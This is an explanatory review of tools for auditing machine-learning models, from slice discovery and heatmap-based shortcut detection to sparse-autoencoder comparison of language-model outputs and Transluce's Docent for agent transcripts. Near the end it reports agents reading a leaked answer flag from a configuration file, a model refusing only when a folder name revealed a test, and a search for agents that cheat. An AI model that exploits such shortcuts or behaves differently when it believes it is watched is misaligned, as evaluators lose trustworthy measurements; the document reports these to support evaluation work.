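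Slice discovery can make the problem worse because it favours groups with many errors. As in the earlier example of zebras with people, a tool may return only the photos of a certain kind that the network got wrong. Those photos may have something more specific in common. If sauce covers the broccoli in all of them, "broccoli on a plate" fits every photo in the slice but is too broad a description of what the network gets wrong.

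Several participants asked to see more photos than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to search the dataset to test a description. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools also search for examples that contradict a hypothesis, because people tend to look for examples that support it.

### Finding every example that fits

For text, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, automated the search for matching examples with a tool called SemSlicer. Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier of toxic comments too often flags harmless comments about Muslims. The search then has four steps:

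1. The developer types a criterion, such as "Muslim".
2. The program turns it into a yes-or-no question, "Is the text related to muslim?" A language model or a person can improve the wording.
3. The program picks eight varied comments from the dataset, and a strong language model answers the question for each. These answers become examples in the prompt.
4. A smaller, cheaper model answers the question for every comment in the dataset. The comments with a "yes" form the slice, and the developer measures the classifier's accuracy on them.

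The example comments in step 3 are optional. The usual alternative to SemSlicer is a keyword search, which misses passages that use other words. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found 6% of the passages about location. A longer list of keywords, which the researchers wrote after reading 30% of those passages, found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets that already recorded which texts belonged to each slice. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which falls when texts are missed or wrongly included. The average was 63.0% without example comments, 71.6% for the best fully automatic version and 75.9% when a researcher also wrote and edited the question.

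Results were much worse on real online comments, where the best average was 59.2%. Each slice in that dataset contained less than 3% of the comments, so even a low error rate can add many wrong comments to a slice. If 60 of 6,000 comments belong to a slice and the model wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the others, the slice gains 59 wrong comments. But some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the dataset's labels. Yang and colleagues reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake and judged that 24 of them did belong.

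A slice from 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $1.70 with the automatic versions, and up to $9.56 when a person helped. The researchers estimate that paying crowdworkers to label the same comments would cost $432. The automatic versions took about 15 minutes or less on two graphics processors.

A slice can reveal a weakness even if some of its texts don't belong in it. If 70% of the texts do belong, and a classifier is 50% accurate on those and 70% accurate on the rest, its measured accuracy on the slice is 56%, still below the 70% it achieves on other texts. The classifiers in the test were significantly less accurate than average on seven of the 26 slices, and the best automatic version of SemSlicer identified all seven.

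SemSlicer also raised one false alarm, for hateful and harmless comments about gay people. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice, slightly above average, but 63.8% on SemSlicer's slice. This is probably because SemSlicer included comments about trans people, on which the classifier's accuracy was only 53.3%. A slice with all the comments about either group would have an accuracy of 62.7% and match the true slice with an F1 of 70%, close to the reported 63.8% and 69.7%. If so, a developer would have found a real problem but attributed it to the wrong group.

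SemSlicer tests a criterion that the user supplies, but people may discover what they want only after seeing the results. In a case study, Yang and colleagues made a slice on "gender" for a researcher who was studying whose opinions language models reflect. Many of the texts merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised that the relevant texts were those about power imbalances, and SemSlicer produced three new slices in seven minutes.

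### How engineers slice their data

A team led by Ángel Alexander Cabrera interviewed 18 practitioners about how they check a model's behaviour, then designed Zeno, a tool for evaluating models. Zeno puts slices, metrics and saved tests in one interface, so a developer can define a slice, measure the model's performance on it and repeat the check on a later version as part of everyday testing.

Developers tend to save groups that are easy to compute. Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing Zeno evaluations, and found 17 kinds of criteria for grouping examples. Most were labels that came with the dataset, such as a text's subject or language, or properties computable in a few lines of code, such as its length. Only one, the topic of a text, required machine learning.

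Researchers often suspect errors that are hard to define in code. An earlier study listed eight hypotheses about errors in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Half were difficult to test with simple programs, including the hypothesis that models struggle with sentences that rely on real-world knowledge. Every new version of a model could therefore pass on a saved set of easily defined slices without being tested for the errors its developers worry about.

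Another set of 18 interviews, by researchers at Delft University of Technology, dealt with image classifiers. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) showed practitioners a model's right and wrong answers and asked how they would decide whether it was ready to use. Practitioners typically formed a hypothesis from a single image. Some refined it by looking at more images, but most never tested it. None used the automatic debugging methods researchers had published.

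### Explanations when nobody knows the shortcut

A shortcut may cause no errors in the test data, so an auditor may have to find it from explanations alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It was 97% accurate when shown only the backgrounds, so it had learned the shortcut. All 15 heatmap methods they tried marked the background as relevant.

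In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers. They saw photos with each model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Depending on the heatmap method, the median rating was 2 or 3 for a model that used the background and 3 or 4 for a sound one. With the Integrated Gradients method, both models had a median of 3.

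Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because it predicted the wrong breeds. Judging a model by its predictions does little to catch shortcuts that cause no errors. People may also rely less on predictions in fields where they cannot easily tell whether the answer is right.

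Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then examined what happens when the user does not know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They kept only networks that clearly used the shortcut, meaning that adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time.

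They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines by collecting images of it.

Heatmaps and training-image rankings can confirm a visible shortcut such as the tag only if the user chooses an input that contains it, and TCAV can do so only if the user suggests the tag as a concept. The researchers had trouble revealing the blur with heatmaps and TCAV even when they tested for it directly.

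Heatmaps also often highlighted tags that the network did not use, so highlighting suggests only that the network may use a tag, which still needs testing.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for a model that used a shortcut.

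| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less confident in the faulty model, but only those who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. The warning also lowered TCAV users' median rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so it may have worked partly by making them more suspicious in general. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, concludes that current explanation methods do not reliably reveal shortcuts and that practitioners struggle to use them.

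*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. The measurements by Adebayo and colleagues do not rule this out. On images without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the shortcut network and a sound one (0.32 to 0.42, where 1 means identical), so the heatmaps may contain a trace of the shortcut. But an auditor usually has no sound network for comparison, and copies of the same network can produce different heatmaps for harmless reasons.

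Participants in these studies judged individual explanations, so the results do not directly measure how well people use clustered heatmaps. Clustering could help people find a tag they did not already suspect, because it may group the images that contain it. It would help less with a blurred background, which people may not recognise as a shortcut even when they see the images side by side.

### Debugging with several kinds of explanation

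Balayn and colleagues gave practitioners more information, in an interface that combined heatmaps with a searchable list of features the model used, such as "cactus" or "red crown". The list came from crowdworkers, who had named what the heatmaps highlighted. The interface also showed which classes the model confused and what a bird expert would look for in each species.

Eighteen practitioners each spent an hour examining a ten-species bird classifier with planted faults. For example, a cactus appeared in every training photo of a Gila woodpecker and in no others. The training photos of pine grosbeaks showed only the red males, so the model mistook yellow females for American goldfinches.

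Two-thirds of the participants identified faults. A fault with a sensible correction earned one point and a fault alone earned half a point, and the average score was 3.5. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations helped. The researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant, so the scores partly reflect that guidance.

Participants rarely considered that a correct answer could rest on the wrong feature unless the researchers prompted them. They usually began with the classes the model confused and paid little attention to those with high accuracy. Some found hidden faults by accident, when they compared heatmaps for errors with heatmaps for correct answers. Others noticed "cactus" or "water" in the list of features for the whole dataset, an overview that individual heatmaps could not provide.

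Explanations also led some people to wrong conclusions. Several assumed that any highlighted feature was good if the model had classified the image correctly and bad if it hadn't. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found images of other species that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other faults. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the program computed the heatmaps.

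Experience in computer vision generally helped, but the most experienced participants tended to stay with the heatmaps they already knew. Those with the least experience often did not know where to start. When participants were stuck, hearing how others had used the interface was enough to help them find faults.

Expert knowledge helped only when people thought to look it up. Two participants worked out that the model had missed the difference in body colour between two woodpeckers. But they did not check the expert notes on pine grosbeaks, which describe how males and females differ, so they missed why the model confused these birds with goldfinches.

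## Testing a suspected shortcut and correcting the model

A cluster or a weak slice can suggest a shortcut but doesn't prove the model uses it, because the feature its images share may only occur alongside the one the model relies on. To test the shared feature, an auditor changes it, keeps the rest of the input the same and measures how much the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag and the padding.

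### Changing one feature

Suppose a classifier gives tagged horse photographs an average "horse" score of 0.90 and untagged ones 0.60. The tag could cause this gap, or the tagged photographs could be clearer. If pasting the tag onto the untagged photographs raises each score by only 0.02, the tag explains little of the gap.

Anders and colleagues define a model's sensitivity to a feature as the average change in its output when a program *h* adds the feature to *n* inputs that lack it:

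*S* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*f*(*h*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)‖

In the example, *S* is 0.02. An auditor can also remove the feature from inputs that have it, but adding it is often easier, since nobody can recover the pixels under an opaque watermark.

Anders and colleagues added features from their ImageNet clusters to every validation image in a set of 100 classes. Adding the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, although its cluster was clearly separate and had high relevance. Accuracy is a coarse measure here, because a watermark can raise the "garbage truck" score without making it the highest.

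### The smallest change that flips a decision

Changing the size of a follicle or the gender of a face is harder to automate than pasting in a watermark, and any such edit requires knowing which feature to change. A counterfactual explanation avoids both problems. It is a version of the input with the smallest meaningful change that leads the model to predict another class, so comparing it with the original shows what the model responded to.

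The change must be meaningful because a network's decision often flips after pixel changes that people can barely see. Such an adversarial example doesn't show which concepts the network uses. Delzer and Bender used a generator called Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which limits this problem. It passes its changes through a diffusion model, an image generator that keeps the result looking like the training data. It also follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer accidental weak spots. SCE tries to change one feature at a time, and when it makes several counterfactuals for one image, it blocks the changes it has already used.

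A counterfactual that turns an unsmiling face into a smiling one by changing the mouth is true, because the correct class changes along with the model's decision. One that only makes the watermark bolder is false, because the person is still not smiling. A false counterfactual still explains the model accurately, and it is evidence of a shortcut.

Counterfactuals can reveal shortcuts that heatmaps miss. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note that heatmaps may not show sensitivity to size and cannot highlight a missing feature. For the follicle classifier, the counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle. For the blond classifier, they added or removed make-up, a more specific feature than the label "gender".

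### Removing a direction from the activations

Once an audit has sorted the images by class and shortcut, developers can use these group labels to correct the model. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, removes the shortcut from the network's activations:

1. The program records the activations at one layer for images of a single class, and splits them by whether the shortcut is present.
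2. It computes a concept vector *v* of length 1 that points from the images without the shortcut towards those with it. One way is to subtract the average activations of the two sets. Another is to train a linear classifier to separate them and use its weights.
3. It computes *z*, the average activations of the images without the shortcut.
4. It inserts a step after the layer that replaces the activations *a* of every input with

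*a*′ = *a* − *v*(*v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*))

The product *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) measures how far an input lies from the average shortcut-free image in the direction of the shortcut. Subtracting that distance along *v* gives all inputs the same position in that direction, so later layers can no longer use the direction to tell them apart.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for a tag and one for a horse. A tagged horse has activations (4, 3), and the average untagged horse has (0, 3). If *v* is (1, 0), P-ClArC changes the tagged horse's activations to (0, 3), which removes the tag and keeps the horse. But if the tagged photographs also showed clearer horses, *v* might be (0.8, 0.6). The result would be (1.44, 1.08), which keeps part of the tag and loses most of the horse. P-ClArC therefore works well only if the valid features lie at right angles to *v*.

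The program uses a single class in the first step for a similar reason. With several classes, *v* would partly point from one class to another. The projection also applies to every class, even though a shortcut for one class may be a valid feature for another.

In its original form, P-ClArC needs no further training, but Delzer and Bender retrained the layers after the projection. The earlier layers have to stay fixed because the network could otherwise learn to represent the shortcut in a new direction.

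### Penalising the direction instead

Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), which *From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced, uses the same vector but changes the network's weights. It continues training with an extra penalty:

*L* = *L*ₒ + *λ*(∇ₐ*f*(*a*) · *v*)²

*L*ₒ is the ordinary loss. The product of the gradient ∇ₐ*f*(*a*) and *v* measures how strongly the output responds to a small step towards the shortcut. If the class score is twice the tag neuron plus the horse neuron, the gradient is (2, 1). With *v* = (1, 0), the product is 2 and the penalty, its square, is 4. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by removing the class score's dependence on the tag neuron.

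The setting *λ* determines how much the penalty counts compared with correct answers. Developers can also limit the penalty to chosen classes. *From Hope to Safety* notes that accuracy on clean images may fall if the shortcut's direction overlaps with those of valid features.

### Rebalancing the groups

Two other methods use group labels without a concept vector. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives groups with a high loss more weight during training, so the network cannot do well by ignoring a small group.

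Deep feature reweighting, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many examples from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the valid features but gives them too little weight. But networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024). They got better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers.

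Both methods depend on the few examples in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender reused training images for the balanced set so that every method had the same data. In most of their datasets, this set had eight images per group. The network had usually memorised all 32 images already, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. A separate set would probably have helped.

### Learning from a teacher

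Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced, creates new examples for the rare groups. It needs no group labels, but it does need a teacher who can recognise the correct class:

1. The program generates counterfactuals for the images in the dataset.
2. The teacher judges whether the correct class has really changed in each one.
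3. The program adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels. An unsmiling face that now has a bold watermark, for example, goes in as "not smiling".
4. The program retrains the network on the larger dataset.

The added face belongs to the group that was rare, so the watermark becomes a less reliable clue. CFKD can work even if the original data contain no such faces.

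CFKD depends on both the teacher's judgements and the generator. When Bender and colleagues tested it on the squares task, a human teacher improved the network, but a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. On cancer images, CFKD raised the average accuracy of the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7% with the SCE generator, but lowered it to 48.4% with DiME and 50.8% with FastDiME.

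### True labels and SpRAy's labels

Delzer and Bender compared all five methods on networks that had learned shortcuts. Four of the methods need group labels, so they tested these first with the true labels and then with labels from SpRAy. The table shows the average accuracy of the four groups on test images for the five datasets where SpRAy produced usable labels. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for true labels and the second is for SpRAy's.

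| Dataset | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% | 79.6% |
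| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% | 83.9% |

On average over these datasets, RR-ClArC improved accuracy by 15.4 percentage points with true labels and 12.1 with SpRAy's labels. P-ClArC improved it by 13.9 points with true labels and 10.7 with SpRAy's. CFKD used neither set of labels and improved accuracy by 21.3 points.

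On Follicles, the one dataset with a natural shortcut, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% accuracy with true labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. The size of this drop is uncertain, because Bender and colleagues report 65.9% for the uncorrected network, although most of their corrected figures for Follicles are the same. Against that baseline, 68.8% would be a small improvement.

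With true labels, CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. It did especially well on the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, where it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2% and no other method exceeded 78.6%. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it made no difference. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals but could not tell why, since judging changes to tissue takes expert knowledge.

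CFKD's teacher was a second network trained for the task on balanced data, which an auditor would rarely have. With four counterfactuals per image, a human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000 images. The comparison does not measure how accurately people would judge them. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

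### Choosing a model with two examples

Some of the differences in the table have little to do with label quality. SpRAy's labels for the symmetric squares data were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's result was 7.2 points higher with those labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this variation to how they chose among corrected networks.

Each method has settings, such as the layer and the type of concept vector. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and, for every method except CFKD, kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. The symmetric datasets have only two validation images in each of their two rare groups, so classifying one more of these images correctly raises the average across the four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

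A poor network can therefore score best by luck. If it is right on 30% of each rare group, it has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of classifying all four rare validation images correctly. P-ClArC's options allowed about 150 combinations. If all 150 networks were this poor and their results were independent, the chance that at least one got all four right would be 70%. A much better network, right on 80% of each rare group, would get all four right only 41% of the time. As with overlapping slices, the results are not independent, but trying more combinations still raises the risk.

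Wrong labels make it harder to choose the best network. For CelebA Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the 20 RR-ClArC networks with the best validation scores varied widely on the test set. The network ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. The concept vector was therefore good enough, but the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice. Group DRO was less affected because it had fewer settings to tune.

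Follicles had more validation images in its rare groups, but with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation score was still little better than choosing at random.

CFKD instead measures feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher judges to be true. If the network has stopped using the shortcut, flipping its decision should require changing the valid feature. This measure avoids relying on two rare images, but any error in the teacher's judgement affects both the training and the choice of network.

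### What a correction adds to the evidence

If removing a suspected shortcut makes a network more accurate on images where the shortcut is misleading, this supports the audit's claim that the network relied on it. The evidence is stronger if a similar but arbitrary change does not help. Anders and colleagues checked this on coloured digits by replacing the concept vector with a random one, which made accuracy considerably worse. In tests that involved further training, they also trained a comparison network for the same length of time without the correction.

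Counterfactuals give a more direct check. Bender and colleagues generated new counterfactuals after CFKD and found that these changed the facial expression instead of the watermark, and the cells inside the follicle instead of its size. These were selected examples, but feedback accuracy measures the same change over a whole validation set.

Higher accuracy does not prove that a network has stopped using a shortcut. *From Hope to Safety* found that P-ClArC improved accuracy on most tasks but usually reduced sensitivity to the shortcut only slightly. RR-ClArC penalises this sensitivity directly and, as one would expect, reduced it more.

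Some tests of a correction are partly circular. In a collection of skin photographs, colourful plasters appeared only beside harmless moles. Anders and colleagues computed a concept vector for the plasters and added it to the activations of all images, which lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. Correcting the model with P-ClArC restored it to 0.96. This shows only that P-ClArC can remove the vector the researchers had added, whether or not that vector represents plasters. They therefore made heatmaps of what the vector responded to, and at a late layer these highlighted the plasters rather than the moles.

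The same check exposed a problem in a classifier of men's and women's faces that used shirt collars as evidence for "male". The concept vector also responded to uncovered ears, which often appeared in the same pictures. After the correction, collars mattered less in pictures of men, but not reliably in pictures of women, who would benefit most. The correction fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones, but overall accuracy fell because the classifier had been 94% accurate and so had many more right answers than wrong ones. Accuracy should also fall when a correction removes a shortcut that works on the test data, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether the correction succeeded or damaged the model.

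## Searching and comparing language-model outputs in bulk

A program can count an image classifier's errors once somebody has labelled the images. But a language model writes text, and often no single answer is right. Two models may answer the same questions equally well while one hedges every claim and the other flatters the user. An auditor may care about such habits even if they don't lower a model's score.

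Auditors also have far more to read now that many language models work as agents. An agent runs commands, browses the web or edits files, and uses each result to choose the next step until it finishes a task. The full record of one run, its transcript, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for studying AI systems. The experiments in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* produced 6,390 runs, many longer than 10,000 words.

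Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks that an agent passes. Like accuracy, this number doesn't show why the agent passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the fix from the project's history. An agent that fails may lack the skill, or only a piece of software. A reader can often tell which from a single transcript, but learns little about the other runs.

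Tools for sorting text in bulk work in one of two ways. Some use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to check every text against the same long list of properties. Others have a language model read each text and answer a question about it.

### A dictionary for activations

An SAE is a network that rewrites the activations of another network. For each token, it takes the activations *x* at one layer of a language model, computes a longer list *a*, and rebuilds *x* from that list as closely as it can:

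*a* = *σ*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Da* + *c*

The matrix *E* is the encoder and *D* is the decoder, while *b* and *c* are constants. In the simplest version, the function *σ* sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is one entry in the dictionary, and the matching number in *a* says how strongly that entry is active. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many entries, for instance by minimising

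‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *aᵢ*

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a token about dogs gives them activations of 3 and 4. The dictionary's three entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 7*λ*. It can also use 5 times the third entry alone, for a penalty of 5*λ*. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the third entry comes to represent dogs, even if both neurons also respond to other things.

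The entries have no labels at first. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label one, which is to give a language model ten phrases that activate the entry and ten that do not, then have it write down what the first ten have in common. The paper used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, in which 61,521 of the 65,536 entries had labels.

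Researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand, or on two models at once to compare them. Jiang and colleagues instead use one "reader" model to study text from any source. The reader processes a document, and for each entry *i* the program keeps the highest activation over all tokens *t*:

*vᵢ* = maxₜ *aᵢₜ*

The resulting vector *v* is an embedding in which every position has a label. For each entry, the program takes the maximum activation across the text's tokens. If the "dogs" entry has activations of 0, 4 and 1 on the three tokens of a short text, its value for the text is 4. One mention of dogs in a long essay can therefore count as much as an essay about dogs. Longer texts also have more chances to activate each entry, so a wordier model may seem to have more of almost every property.

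### Comparing models by what they write

To compare two sets of documents, the program counts how often each entry is active in each set and lists the entries with the largest differences. With more than two sets, it takes an entry's frequency in the target set and subtracts the highest frequency in any other set. For example, an entry that is active in 60% of the target model's answers, and in 40% and 25% of two other models' answers, scores 20 percentage points.

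Jiang and colleagues tested this on film descriptions of different genres and on answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five entries with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related property and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some partial matches would be hard to interpret without knowing the answer. For example, one of the top entries for an "organised" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

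When the differences between models were unknown, the program relabelled the 200 strongest entries and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. An AI judge then checked every response for each hypothesised property. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other leading models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 went through the possible readings and asked for more context.

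Some of the 61,521 properties will differ between models by chance, as with slices. But with 1,000 responses per model, the probability of a chance gap of 12 points or more in any property would be below 1%, even if every property appeared in half of the responses. The two Grok-4 differences are well above 12 points.

Alternatively, a language model can read pairs of responses, propose differences and then summarise or cluster them. Jiang and colleagues built two versions of this method, which used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method and found smaller differences on average. The SAE method saves the most tokens when comparing many models, because it can reuse each embedding, while the language model has to reread the responses for every comparison. The SAE method's hypotheses were also more specific, such as "asks clarifying questions" rather than "flawed reasoning".

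### A phrase that Tulu-3 learned

The same embeddings can reveal properties that tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues measure this by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*)P(*j*))] / −ln P(*i*, *j*)

P(*i*) is the share of documents with property *i*, and P(*i*, *j*) is the share with both. The NPMI is 0 for independent properties and 1 for properties that always appear together. If 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, and all 10 contain emojis, as do 40 other documents, the NPMI is 0.65.

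There are about 1.9 billion possible pairs of labelled entries. Many of the strongest pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the program drops pairs whose labels have similar meanings. In a test, the researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations, which included Croatian with emojis and baseball rules with slang. A language model given the whole collection only sometimes found them, and its answer changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

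They then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. Mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts correlated with "hope" in the responses. The researchers read these examples and found that many of the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the model that wrote the training answers had been instructed to use.

This finding was about the data, so they still had to test whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. They wrote new prompts that varied five suspected triggers and counted how often the phrase appeared. Tulu-3 used it, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems of that form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never did. The phrase is harmless, but a similar search could expose a harmful trigger without anyone having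 to guess it first.

### Clustering and searching by a chosen property

An ordinary embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. If an embedding's entries are labelled, a user can keep only those that concern, say, tone or reasoning style. The program then measures how alike two texts are by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has. It clusters the texts with a spectral method, as SpRAy does with heatmaps.

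Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems into clusters about money, time and counting objects. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 entries closest to "step by step reasoning", the clusters reflected how the solutions were written. Some used "first" and "then", some used "so" and "since", and some contained only calculations. These clusters were less distinct. Using only the cluster descriptions, a language model put 55% to 75% of the solutions back in their original cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for the ordinary embeddings.

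Filtering also helps find texts by how they behave rather than what they discuss. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE embedding returned one that kept repeating the same French words. Across six collections, SAE search matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. It did best on chat responses and similar text, which resemble the SAE's training data.

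An auditor can find only the features in the SAE's dictionary. Goodfire had removed many harmful features from its SAE, and a safety audit might need those features most. Their removal may explain why roughly 4,000 entries had no labels. The service that Jiang and colleagues used also accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text, far too few for most agent transcripts.

### Reading transcripts with Docent

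*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Transluce's tool Docent, which takes the second route. A language model summarises each transcript and marks mistakes and unexpected actions. The user can search all the transcripts with a description such as "cases where the agent needed to connect to the Internet but failed". For each match, Docent briefly explains how the transcript fits the query. A large model proposes categories for these explanations, and a smaller one sorts the explanations into them.

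Meng and colleagues tried Docent on InterCode, a set of security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string. GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of them over five runs on each of 79 tasks. They clustered the reasons it got stuck and saw that many involved missing tools. They then clustered again to list the missing tools. After they installed these and turned on network access, the same model solved 78%.

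Eleven of the remaining tasks had not been solved in any run. The researchers read the transcripts by hand and judged four of these tasks to be broken. One, for example, asked for the owner of an internet address whose ownership had since changed. GPT-4o could solve five of the other seven after a small hint or correction, such as a reminder to open a file named "hidden". A failed task in the original score could therefore result from a missing program, a wrong answer key, a near miss or a real lack of skill.

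Docent can also restart a run from an earlier point with one thing changed, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a photograph. In Cybench, another set of security puzzles, a search for unintended shortcuts found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the flag in a configuration file accidentally left in the system. When the researchers removed the flag from what the agent saw, it failed all ten times. In a test of harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarise a story after an error message showed the folder name "benchmark/harmful_tools". When the researchers shortened the name to "tools", Claude no longer refused.

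By 2026, users could have a coding agent plan such an investigation. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a plan as a chain of two kinds of steps. Query steps use a database language to filter and count recorded data, such as scores and model names. Reading steps send material to a language model. According to the Transluce documentation, a typical plan selects 100 runs, sends a language model the same question about each run in a separate call, then passes all 100 answers to one further call that groups them. Users can review and approve each reading step before it runs.

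### Why a newer model scored lower

One such investigation concerned Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on it than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, with the same tools and instructions. To repeat the analysis, users can type a request, provided by Transluce, for Docent to find the tasks where the newer model does worse, compare a failed run with the older model's successful runs on the same task, and check whether the failures it identifies account for the gap.

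The gap in scores seems to come from time-outs. Transluce's summary in 3b1b Talent's *Transluce* reports that GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%, although the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. If about a third of the additional time-outs would otherwise have been successes, they would explain the whole gap. Rerunning the tasks with a longer limit, or with the limit stated in the instructions, would test this. Whether slowness should count against a model depends on its use, but a user who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was worse at the tasks themselves.

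*Benchmarks as Software* also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using automatic checks and AI judges. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though their ranking hardly changed. Users helped find problems too, and Terminal-Bench (2026) credits their reports for many of the fixes. It also thanks the Docent team, among others.

Faulty tasks can make an agent look much less capable than it is when a benchmark requires consistent success. τ-Bench Airline simulates airline customer service. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in its tasks had lowered leading agents' measured rate of passing all five attempts at a task by nearly 50%.

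### Looking for cheating

Scores can also be too high. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its past transcripts for runs in which an agent passed without doing what the task was meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman published the results in December 2025.

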